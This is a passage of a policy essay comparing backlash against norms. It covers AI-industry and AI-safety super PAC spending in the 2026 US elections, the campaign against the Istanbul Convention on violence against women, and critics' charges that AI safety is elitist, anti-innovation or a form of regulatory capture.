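The founders of Leading the Future borrowed its design from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, built up a huge fund before the 2024 elections, punished candidates who favored regulation and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future also backs both parties, through separate arms called Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It gave each arm $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The separate arms let the same donors appeal to voters in both parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA," Donald Trump's movement,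 and another AI super PAC's ad calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior."

The network wants a single national framework for AI that preempts state laws, and it tries to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. Its main target in 2026 was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the primary would probably decide the race because the seat was safely Democratic. That made the primary an efficient place to spend. Leading the Future and its main rival together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost.

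Some of the network's own spending is hard to follow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this practice breaks federal disclosure rules.

This is certainly counter-mobilization, the building of groups and funds to oppose a norm that others promote. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, told CNBC that lawmakers should settle on the right regulatory structure "now and urgently." Whether this is also backlash depends on what the national framework would contain. A federal law that copied California's duties would move the norm from the state to the federal level. If Congress overrode the states and required little of developers, the effect would be close to repeal.

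### Public First and its allies

The Bores race had two well-funded sides because supporters of regulation had copied the model. Public First appeared a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. A third super PAC is bipartisan. A nonprofit, Public First Action, stands behind them and campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. The network holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier developers need binding rules soon.

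Public First Action gets much of its money from inside the AI industry. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026, and the company's gifts had reached $40 million by November. Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, though the gifts may free other donations for campaigning. Amodei gave $1 million to the election side, and Anthropic researchers also contributed.

By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic's first gift. Its organizers attributed the total to a reaction against super PACs attacking supporters of regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organizers have an interest in this explanation, but it fits Bob's account of networks that grow by pointing to each other.

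Gage lists two smaller allies of Public First. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backs You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street have helped fund Dream NYC. OpenAI's president has funded the opposing side.

Gage puts two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, in a separate camp, the "AI populists." Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Two Democratic operatives, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, lead Tomorrow Together. The populists care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic accidents, and they aim to make the industry's money so politically damaging that candidates refuse it. They are useful allies for Public First against candidates backed by Leading the Future, but the alliance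 could become awkward if they turned the same argument against Anthropic's money.

### Counting the money

According to Gage, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million on the elections by November 6, 2026, while the pro-industry side had spent $27.9 million. The figures come from the news publication Transformer, whose tracker covers a chosen list of committees and uses only Federal Election Commission filings, as its *About This Tracker* explains.

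Two other counts, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) and the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), give a different impression because they group both camps together as industry money. The second adds up what AI companies, executives and investors gave, whether or not the groups had spent it. The table lists these totals beside the networks' own fundraising claims.

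| Source | Date (2026) | What it measures | Pro-industry | Safety and populist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About April 10 | Election spending | $8.15 million | $3.56 million |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | June 22 | Election spending, including Meta's | $28.2 million | $18.9 million |
| Transformer, cited by Gage | November 6 | Election spending | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
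| The networks' own statements | April and June | Money raised | Over $140 million | $80 million (Public First Action only) |
| Campaign Legal Center | September 29 | Money given by the industry | Over $180 million for both sides together | |

Timing explains part of the disagreement, since the pro-industry side was ahead by more than two to one in April. The choice of committees also matters. The two trackers cannot be counting the same things, because the June figure for pro-industry spending is higher than Transformer's figure for November, even though Leading the Future spent millions on the general election in between. Some counts leave out one side by design. Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) announced a tracker, run by the advocacy group Demand Progress, that follows only Leading the Future. A tracker built on election filings also misses most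 of what a nonprofit spends on policy work, including work funded by Anthropic's gifts.

Transformer's November total is decent evidence that safety and populist groups together outspent the industry's side on federal candidates, but it is little help in judging which side has more money. Leading the Future finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent, so its lower spending was partly a choice.

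The Campaign Legal Center's description of a tiny, wealthy industry drowning out everyone else fits the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 better than the 2026 elections, though Musk supported even that bill. By 2026, there was plenty of money behind the public's worries about AI, but a good deal of it came from a frontier developer and its staff. The biggest contest, over Bores, was largely between two groups of AI investors and executives.

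Supporters of gun control never had a backer within the gun industry like the one AI safety advocates have in Anthropic. When Smith & Wesson agreed to a deal that met some of their demands, they distrusted it and the NRA punished the company. Nobody in the AI industry has been able to punish Anthropic in that way, which makes it harder for opponents of safety norms to speak for the whole industry. Anthropic's backing also leaves the norms' best-funded defenders dependent on a company that those norms are supposed to restrain.

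## The campaign against the Istanbul Convention

A treaty against domestic violence is harder to campaign against than the ban on gun sales in Brazil's 2005 referendum, because gun buyers had something to lose and hardly anyone will defend domestic violence. Opponents of the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, instead attacked its use of the word "gender". They said the word came from a foreign elite that wanted to remake the family, much as critics of AI safety call it an elite project. They took Turkey out of the treaty, kept several other countries from joining, and in 2025 persuaded Latvia's parliament to vote to leave.

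### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Istanbul in 2011. Governments that ratify it must criminalize stalking, forced marriage, female genital mutilation and sex without consent. They must also provide shelters and a free 24-hour helpline, and give authorities the power to order a violent partner out of the home immediately. A committee of independent experts reviews each country and publishes its findings.

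The dispute arose from Article 3, which defines gender as the "socially constructed roles, behaviours, activities and attributes that a given society considers appropriate" for women and men. A man who thinks that husbands may discipline their wives has usually learned it from the people around him, and the drafters wanted governments to change such beliefs as well as punish the violence. Other articles build on this idea by requiring governments to work against customs based on stereotyped roles and to teach non-stereotyped roles in schools where appropriate. Governments must also protect victims without discriminating on grounds including sexual orientation and gender identity.

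A government cannot opt out of Article 3, which defines gender, and ratify the rest of the treaty. The convention allows reservations, which are formal opt-outs, only for a short list of provisions, and Article 3 is not among them. Croatia ratified in 2018 with a declaration that the treaty did not oblige it to introduce "gender ideology." Such a declaration states how a government interprets the treaty but doesn't remove any duties. Someone who objects only to the wording of Article 3 must therefore accept it or oppose the whole treaty.

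### How one word came to stand for the treaty

The phrase "gender ideology" is older than the convention. Vatican officials and Catholic writers developed the idea in the 1990s, when "gender" was becoming common in United Nations documents on women's rights. As Schopmans and Cupać (2021) explain in *Engines of Patriarchy*, an essay on AI governance, the convention's critics use the phrase for a doctrine they think undermines traditional family roles. Hardly anyone claims to believe in gender ideology, so no one can say with authority what it excludes.

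This vagueness helped unite largely unrelated grievances. A parent worried about sex education and a voter tired of instructions from Brussels could both object to "gender," even if neither opposed women's shelters. Kováts and Põim summed this up in the title of their 2015 edited book, *Gender as Symbolic Glue*.

International groups gave local opponents allies and ready-made arguments. Schopmans and Cupać describe the World Congress of Families, which organizations of the American Christian right set up. It has held yearly conferences since 2012, where activists and friendly governments plan, among other things, how to get phrases such as "the natural family" into UN documents. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, have addressed these meetings. In 2018, 333 nongovernmental organizations asked the Council of Europe to revise the Istanbul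 Convention and remove its "ideological" parts. The coalition resembles the one Bob described between American Christian conservatives and Islamic organizations.

These groups look for progressive terms in a draft and try to have them weakened or deleted. In 2019, American diplomats threatened to veto a UN Security Council resolution against sexual violence in war because they read the phrase "sexual and reproductive health" as a euphemism for abortion. The other members dropped the phrase to save the resolution. Schopmans and Cupać call this a "spoiling" strategy. It works because the objectors rank the protection of the unborn and the traditional family above everything else in the document, so they can credibly threaten to block it.

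In Bulgaria, domestic parties and the Bulgarian Orthodox Church took up the argument. The government asked parliament to ratify the convention in January 2018, but withdrew the proposal after its nationalist coalition partners, the opposition Socialists and the Church objected. Bulgarian has one ordinary word, *pol*, for both sex and gender, so the treaty's distinction between them sounded foreign. The English word "gender," spelled in Cyrillic, soon became an insult for gay and transgender people. By then the debate had shifted from how to protect women to what kind of country Bulgaria should be.

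Supporters' replies often fit their opponents' story. Before the Latvian vote, more than 22,000 people signed a petition saying that membership had "increased international trust in Latvia," LRT (2025) reported, and over a dozen European countries wrote to lawmakers asking them to reconsider. These are sensible points for a small country that depends on its allies, but they would hardly have reassured a voter who already suspected that foreigners were behind the treaty.

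### The objections and the replies

Most opponents do not argue that women should tolerate violence. Daily Baltic's *Latvia's next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026) reports that Ilze Indriksone of the National Alliance, a Latvian nationalist party, supports the treaty's measures against violence but rejects its definition of gender. Many who share this view believe that being a man or a woman is a biological fact, and that a law describing the roles of the sexes as social constructions takes sides in an argument voters have not settled.

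Defenders answer that the definition concerns roles and does not change the legal categories of man and woman. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, told Armenia in 2019 that the treaty does not oblige countries to recognize same-sex marriage. This answers the more extreme claims but not the whole objection, because the treaty does ask governments and schools to change how people think about the roles of men and women. Someone who believes those roles are natural or God-given may have read the treaty correctly and disagree with it.

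Other opponents call the treaty unnecessary. Latvian politicians argued that the country could tighten its own laws without it, LRT reported. Edgars Tavars, a minister from the party that won Latvia's 2026 election, said the convention did not directly protect women from violence, according to LA.LV's *AS norauj rokasbremzi Stambulas konvencijas jautājumā*. The MARTA Centre, a Latvian women's rights group, replied that Latvia had strengthened its laws because of the convention and that the new measures saved lives every day. Latvia could have passed the same laws by itself, but it is less clear whether it would have. Without the treaty, no outside experts would be checking how well the laws work.

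Some replies to the campaign are weaker than they sound. *Latvia votes to withdraw from Istanbul Convention* reports that Theodoros Roussopoulos, the president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, said murders of women and other violence had risen sharply in Turkey since it left the convention. Even if that is right, it does not show that leaving caused the rise, because Turkey kept its own domestic violence law. Amnesty International (2025) blamed the Latvian vote on "powerful anti-rights groups spreading harmful disinformation." False claims about the treaty did circulate widely, but they do not account for legislators who understood its definition of gender and disliked it.

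The claim that foreigners imposed the treaty is weakest in Turkey, the only country where opponents got the government to withdraw. Turkey hosted the signing and was the first country to ratify. Its parliament approved the treaty in 2011 with no votes against, under the same governing party that later took the country out of it.

### Where the treaty fell and where it held

The table compares six disputes. Bulgaria and Hungary never ratified, so opponents there prevented the norm from becoming binding and did not undo it.

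| Place | Main decisions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Constitutional Court rules against the treaty, 8 to 4, on July 27, 2018 | Not a party |
| Turkey | President withdraws by decree on March 20, 2021, without a vote in parliament | The only country to have left |
| Poland | Justice minister calls for exit in July 2020; a new government drops the court challenge in January 2024 | Still a party |
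| European Union | European Parliament consents on May 10, 2023, in votes of 472 to 62 and 464 to 81; EU joins on June 28 | Party, within the EU's own powers |
| Latvia | Parliament votes to leave, 56 to 32, on October 30, 2025, then sends the law back to committee on November 5 | Still a party |
| Hungary | Parliament rejects ratification, 115 to 35, in May 2020; a new prime minister promises it on November 12, 2026 | Signed, not yet ratified |

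Bulgaria's Constitutional Court held that the treaty blurred the boundary between the sexes, which the country's constitution treats as biological. It added that a society unable to tell men from women could not protect women from violence. In 2021, Latvia's Constitutional Court found no conflict between the treaty and the Latvian constitution. Judges could evidently read Article 3 either way, so constitutional courts could not reliably protect the treaty.

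President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew Turkey from the convention by a decree issued overnight, which took effect on July 1, 2021. His communications office said that people "attempting to normalize homosexuality" had hijacked the convention. Women's groups and opposition parties argued that a president could not withdraw alone from a treaty that parliament had approved. The Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, rejected their challenge in 2022.

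In Poland, Justice Minister Zbigniew Ziobro called the convention a feminist invention in 2012 and announced in July 2020 that the country should leave it. Ordo Iuris, a conservative Catholic legal organization, campaigned for a replacement treaty on the rights of the family, which would have given opponents an alternative norm to promote. Rather than start the withdrawal, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether the treaty was lawful. The tribunal had not ruled when the governing party lost power in 2023, and the next prime minister, Donald Tusk, withdrew the request.

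The EU signed the convention in 2017, but its governments then waited years for a consensus that the objecting countries refused to join. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice advised that the governments could approve joining the convention by qualified majority, a weighted vote that a few countries cannot block. They did so in 2023, when six member states had still not ratified it. The treaty now binds the EU in areas such as asylum and the treatment of its own staff, but the EU's accession does not oblige Bulgaria to ratify.

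Hungary may reverse its position. Europaportalen's *Ungern vill ratificera Istanbulkonventionen* (2026) reports that the country signed the convention in 2014 but never ratified it under Orbán. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced on November 12 that the government intends to ratify it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Pledges to Ratify European Treaty to Protect Women from Violence* (2026). New Vision's *Hungary to ratify treaty protecting women after 12 years* (2026) reports that Magyar said 44 women legislators from the governing party had proposed the move. The government will put ratification to parliament as part of a wider package on violence, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary to Seek Istanbul Convention Ratification in Women's Protection Package* (2026). The package would also give the police more power to remove offenders from the home. Including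 the treaty in this package keeps attention on practical protection, where its opponents have the least to say. Crediting the women legislators makes the promise look like the choice of Hungarian women rather than a concession to Brussels.

The dispute has spread to other treaties. Lithuania's parliament rejected a convention on violence and harassment at work. Kauno diena used the phrase "through the back door" in the headline of its story, *„Per užpakalines duris“: Seimas*, and filed it under the Istanbul Convention. People who come to distrust a norm may start looking for it in related agreements.

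### Latvia's unfinished exit

Latvia ratified the convention in November 2023, seven and a half years after signing it. In September 2025, the right-wing opposition party Latvia First proposed leaving. The party argued that the treaty imposed gender theories at odds with traditional family values, according to Brussels Signal's *Latvian parliament votes to quit Istanbul Convention on protecting women from violence* (2025). Parliament voted to leave on October 30 by 56 to 32, with two abstentions (Silk, *Latvia votes to exit treaty opposing violence against women*, 2025). The Union of Greens and Farmers, a party in the governing coalition, voted with the opposition, and the measure could not have passed without a split in the coalition.

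Euronews (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people demonstrated against withdrawal the evening before the vote, and about 20 demonstrated for it the next day. Crowd size is a poor measure of public opinion, since people who have just lost something turn out more readily than people who are content. Still, the gap suggests that the strength of the Convention's opponents lay in parliament.

President Edgars Rinkēvičs could not veto the law, but he used his power to return it to parliament once. More than 60,000 people had signed an appeal asking for this by then or soon afterward. On November 5 parliament sent the law back to its Foreign Affairs Committee and set November 1, 2026, as the deadline for proposals, according to Saeima's *Draft law on Latvia's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention* (2025). The deadline fell four weeks after the next election, so the outgoing parliament would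 have no time to complete the withdrawal. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa called the decision "a victory for democracy, the rule of law, and women's rights," Eunews (2025) reported. About 10,000 people still protested the following evening. Litvina (2026), in *Ko nākamā Saeima darīs ar Stambulas konvenciju?*, describes it as the largest protest in many years.

Siliņa's government ended before the election. Andris Kulbergs formed a new one in 2026, and its parties agreed to leave ideologically sensitive questions alone, above all the convention. Latkovskis (2026), in *Iezīmējas Stambulas 2.0 kontūras*, writes that politicians had already used the issue to help break up Siliņa's coalition. The new partners therefore had a selfish reason to avoid it, whatever they thought of the treaty.

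Kulbergs's party, the United List, won the election on October 3, 2026. A few days later, Tavars, one of its ministers, said it would be wiser to pause because a hasty exit could do harm. Kulbergs then suggested a consultative referendum, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026). Edgars Pastars, a constitutional lawyer, replied that such a referendum would need a constitutional amendment, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). He added that the new parliament was free to leave the convention off its agenda.

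On November 17 parliament approved a coalition of the United List and the National Alliance by 57 votes to 34. Xinhua's *Latvian parliament approves new coalition gov't* (2026) reports that the two parties hold 51 of the 100 seats. Their program lists family values as a priority, but the summary in Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund* (2026) does not mention the convention. Latvia remains a party to the treaty in late 2026, mainly because the largest party has other priorities, but the question of withdrawal is only on hold. An ordinary majority was enough to pass the withdrawal law in 2025, and the coalition has one if its members vote together.

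### Why Turkey left and the others stayed

Turkey differed most clearly from Poland and Latvia in how many people had to agree to withdraw. Erdoğan could withdraw Turkey by decree, and the treaty's notice period is only about three months. In Poland, the justice minister wanted to leave, but the prime minister preferred to refer the question to a court. In Latvia, opponents of the treaty won the vote in parliament, but the president could delay the withdrawal.

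Public resistance mattered too, but it cannot alone explain the difference, because Turkish women also protested in large numbers. Latvians protested while the decision was still open, which gave nervous legislators a reason to use the delay the president had offered. Turkish protesters were opposing an exit that their president had already declared. Foreign pressure seems to have mattered less, since the Latvian parliament voted to leave despite the letter from other European countries.

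Delay saved the treaty in Poland because an election then removed the government that opposed it. In Latvia, the election brought the National Alliance into government, and the treaty survived because the coalition's leaders wanted to avoid controversy. A pause gives the treaty's defenders time, but it doesn't guarantee that the next government will be more supportive.

Opponents have had much more success preventing countries from ratifying the convention than persuading members to leave. Nearly forty countries have ratified it and one has left, while Bulgaria, Hungary and several others have gone years without ratifying. This is what Bloomfield's account of the status quo would predict. But one exit is too few to support a firm rule, and a few more votes like Latvia's could quickly change the pattern.

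### Measuring the effect of transnational backlash

Velasco (2023), in *Transnational Backlash and the Deinstitutionalization of Liberal Norms*, examines whether opponents who organize across borders usually slow or reverse LGBT+ rights, which individual disputes cannot show. Velasco found that exposure to global norms produces policy backlashes as well as expansions, depending on a country's place in two sets of international networks, one supporting LGBT+ rights and one opposing them. Scholars usually expect countries with more international ties to adopt more liberal laws, which is roughly how Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade works.

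Velasco collected original data and used three kinds of statistical model, according to a seminar announcement from Penn Sociology. Time-series cross-section models compare countries with one another and with their own past. Multinomial models can treat an expansion of rights, a retreat and no change as separate outcomes, so that a repeal is not counted as slow progress. Groups opposed to LGBT+ rights may make a government hostile to those rights, but a hostile government may also attract such groups. Cross-lagged panel models help to work out whether the groups or the hostility tends to come first, though they cannot rule out a third cause behind both, such as a religious revival.

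The finding undermines the assumption that more conferences, treaties and international memberships must strengthen a norm, since opponents can use the same channels. It is conditional, though, and does not support the idea that global norms generally backfire or that campaigners would do better to keep quiet abroad. Applying it to a treaty on violence against women is a fairly small extrapolation, because the campaigns share the language of "gender ideology" and many of the same supporters.

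Comparative studies suggest that domestic organization also matters. *The gay rights backlash* contrasts the United States, where gay rights met strong resistance, with Latin America, which introduced them faster and with little backlash despite being the most Catholic region. It concludes that a backlash requires well-organized opponents and a receptive public. *The transnational force of anti-LGBT+ politics in Latin America*, however, finds that mild measures in the same region, such as anti-bullying campaigns in Brazil, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru, provoked extreme reactions because they gave opponents a cause that could unite a diverse coalition. Both accounts may be right if opponents can mobilize people more easily over schools, where parents fear for their children, than over marriage law. The Istanbul Convention's school provisions would then be a greater liability than its drafters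 probably expected.

Ayoub and Stoeckl's *The Global Resistance to LGBTIQ Rights* discusses Hungary, Russia and Uganda, which differ greatly in religion, culture and economic policy. All three nevertheless passed laws restricting LGBT+ rights, and none was a liberal democracy. The similarity of the laws is consistent with opponents copying one another, but governments that want a convenient enemy could also have arrived at them separately.

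### One word in an AI agreement

In October 2020 the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states meet, was about to adopt joint conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. Poland objected to the words "gender equality," arguing that a text on AI did not need the term "gender" because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not use it. Neither side gave way, so Germany, which was chairing the talks, issued the text as the chair's own conclusions, which did not need everyone's consent.

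Schopmans and Cupać call the document largely symbolic and were more worried about what would come next. They predicted that as governments moved from principles to binding rules, opponents of gender equality would threaten to veto entire AI laws over such terms. Negotiators would have to drop the terms or see the negotiations collapse. They expected resistance to grow as gender equality became more prominent in the texts.

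Most major AI agreements since then have included language on gender equality. In November 2021, while Poland's conservative government was still in office, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics with a chapter on gender. All 27 EU governments, including Orbán's, endorsed the final text of the AI Act in February 2024, although the act mentions gender equality in its preamble and in a provision on voluntary codes of conduct. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI that requires governments to respect "equality, including gender equality." Hungary and Turkey, both members of the Council, did not stop it.

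Voting rules explain part of this. Poland could deny the Council unanimity in 2020, but the AI Act needed only a qualified majority, so neither Poland nor Hungary could have vetoed it alone. Governments also had more to lose over the AI Act. A government that fights a major market law over a phrase in the preamble may lose influence over the parts its companies care about, whereas it loses almost nothing by rejecting symbolic conclusions. But voting rules do not explain the UNESCO recommendation, where a determined government could at least have broken the consensus. The spoilers seem to have cared less about AI than Schopmans and Cupać feared.

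The closest case to the essay's prediction came from Washington. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit. But Vice President JD Vance's speech there mainly attacked heavy regulation, and the United Kingdom also refused to sign, citing concerns about global governance and national security. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the government's standards agency to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. This fits what the essay says about removing disputed words. The rest of the guide stayed in place, however, so this is not a case of opponents blocking a whole agreement to remove one term.

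## The charges that AI safety is elitist and anti-innovation

American critics of AI safety often blame effective altruism. Unlike "gender ideology," it is a real movement with members, donors and published surveys, so outsiders can check much of what the critics allege.

Critics of AI safety make four main charges: that safety rules protect the largest companies, that a small and unrepresentative movement is behind the rules, that the rules slow innovation and help China, and that talk of human extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Some critics want no special rules for AI developers, while others want stricter ones. Two critics can therefore make the same charge when one disputes that a norm is valid and the other disputes only how it is applied.

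### Effective altruism and its ties to AI safety

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. In the 2010s the movement focused on causes such as malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. Some effective altruists then became "longtermists," who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. On this view, if advanced AI could end human history, reducing that risk even slightly looks like an excellent use of money.

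Effective altruism influenced AI safety through both grants and jobs. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. Groups like it have also funded years of research into keeping AI under human control. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, do not call themselves effective altruists.

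These ties are too strong to dismiss as the critics' invention. They also make it hard to describe effective altruism as simply hostile to AI, since its money and members helped build the leading companies.

### Protection for large companies

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. A large company can afford lawyers and testing teams that a startup can't, so a rule that costs both the same amount may give the large company an advantage.

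Some supporters of regulation make a more specific version of the charge. In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow its improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Slowing every company could help the leader stay ahead. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) called Amodei's proposal a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out.

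Karpf's objection is about how safety norms are applied, specifically who should write and enforce the rules. Vance's comes closer to disputing their validity, because if every request for regulation is a disguised attack on competitors, no safety rule deserves support.

Supporters of the existing laws reply that small companies are exempt. *AI #132 Part 2*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, ridicules the claim that rules based on a model's size favor large developers over newcomers, since such rules apply only to large developers. This is a good defense of the laws in California and New York, where the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, but a poor one of pacing. The company with the most to lose from pacing may be a well-funded challenger six months behind the leader, and no threshold meant for startups would exempt it.

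In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long defended effective altruism, considers three accusations about AI companies' motives: they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, they want to distract people from present harms, or they want rules that shut out competitors. He rejects all three, partly because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology, and a 62-page transcript survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that developers might neglect safety in an arms race and would need to cooperate.

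Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account in which Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired at OpenAI that year, proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, who later helped fund Leading the Future, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The idea of pacing is therefore older than Anthropic, and it began as an argument against putting one company's lead first.

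This record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product. It is weaker evidence against Karpf's argument, because capture does not require dishonesty. An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the safety rules that are easiest for their own company to follow.

The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence on whether they want safety rules as a barrier to competitors. A company that did would probably have welcomed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called regulation "essential" before Congress and was lobbying against a safety provision fifteen months later. But this behavior would also fit a company that likes the idea of regulation and opposes any rule that would burden it.

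The best test of these charges is whether leading companies support rules that burden them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. They include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Both would burden Anthropic. A month earlier, though, representatives of Anthropic and three competitors had declined to let independent tests automatically block a release. It would also help to compare compliance costs for a company just above the revenue threshold with those for one ten times its size.

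### A small movement behind the rules

The second charge is that a narrow group has presented its own concerns as everyone's. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 percent leaned left, about 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. Few people would choose such a group to speak for their country or for humanity.

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, claimed that public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their funding to a small number of donors.

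The charge has left-wing versions too. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite adopted effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety research to drone regulation. Actual drone regulators spent years studying how to keep drones from hitting passenger jets. Greenwood imagines a country that instead pays bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and attack people with drones. Greenwood's point is that many AI safety researchers share houses, parties and reading lists with the developers they are supposed to check, while people with experience of ordinary safety regulation are out of work.

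Greenwood wants AI regulated, but by different people, so the dispute is over how safety norms are applied. Sacks challenges their validity. If a few donors manufactured the fear behind the norms, developers have no reason to feel bound by them.

One reply is that a worry can be justified whatever its source, and that many people outside the movement share this one. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Respondents may have been more worried than those who did not answer, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, a view held by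 more than half of such a sample is hard to call fringe.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, have also warned of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, though he rejects the same kind of appeal to self-interest when critics use it against Amodei.

The conservative group Humans First is a harder case. Effective altruists had a role in founding it, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. In May 2026 more than sixty Trump loyalists, including the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Some of Trump's allies suspected "astroturf," a campaign that wealthy interests disguise as grassroots support. They may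 be right about who did the organizing. But Bannon has no obvious reason to front for liberal philanthropists, and the signers risked their own standing with Trump. Outside organizers can strengthen convictions that people already hold, as the gun lobby did when it helped Brazilian activists.

Sacks's claim would be stronger if concern about AI rose mainly where and when these groups spent money, and faded when they stopped. A map of donors cannot show that, but it does support the more modest complaint that a few foundations have greatly influenced which dangers researchers study.

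### Innovation and China

Critics of AI safety rules argue that American developers keep their lead over China by moving fast, and that every compulsory test or audit takes time. Chinese developers would not have to follow American rules, so caution would make a rival more powerful as well as delay product launches. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Leading the Future defends AI's growth as critical to countering China. Administration officials make the same case against effective altruism.

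Delay also does harm that has nothing to do with China. Vance warned in Paris that excessive rules might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." Amodei unintentionally provides the strongest support for this argument. In his essay on pacing, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, each year of unnecessary delay will cause deaths.

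Free-market authors do not all draw the same conclusion. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, recommends light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Disagreement about how heavy the rules should be is a dispute over application. The China argument becomes a dispute over validity when speakers use it against any burden at all, since every rule takes some time to follow.

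The best reply depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents probably take very little of a frontier developer's time, so these duties are unlikely to decide a race between countries. Pacing rules, however, are meant to slow development, so critics are right about their immediate effect, and supporters have to show that the extra safety is worth the delay.

Amodei's answer on China is to preserve the American lead by restricting chip exports. In January 2026, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" by selling it American ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The United States could then use part of its lead to work on safety. The plan depends on the export controls working and on China not catching up in chipmaking sooner than Amodei expects.

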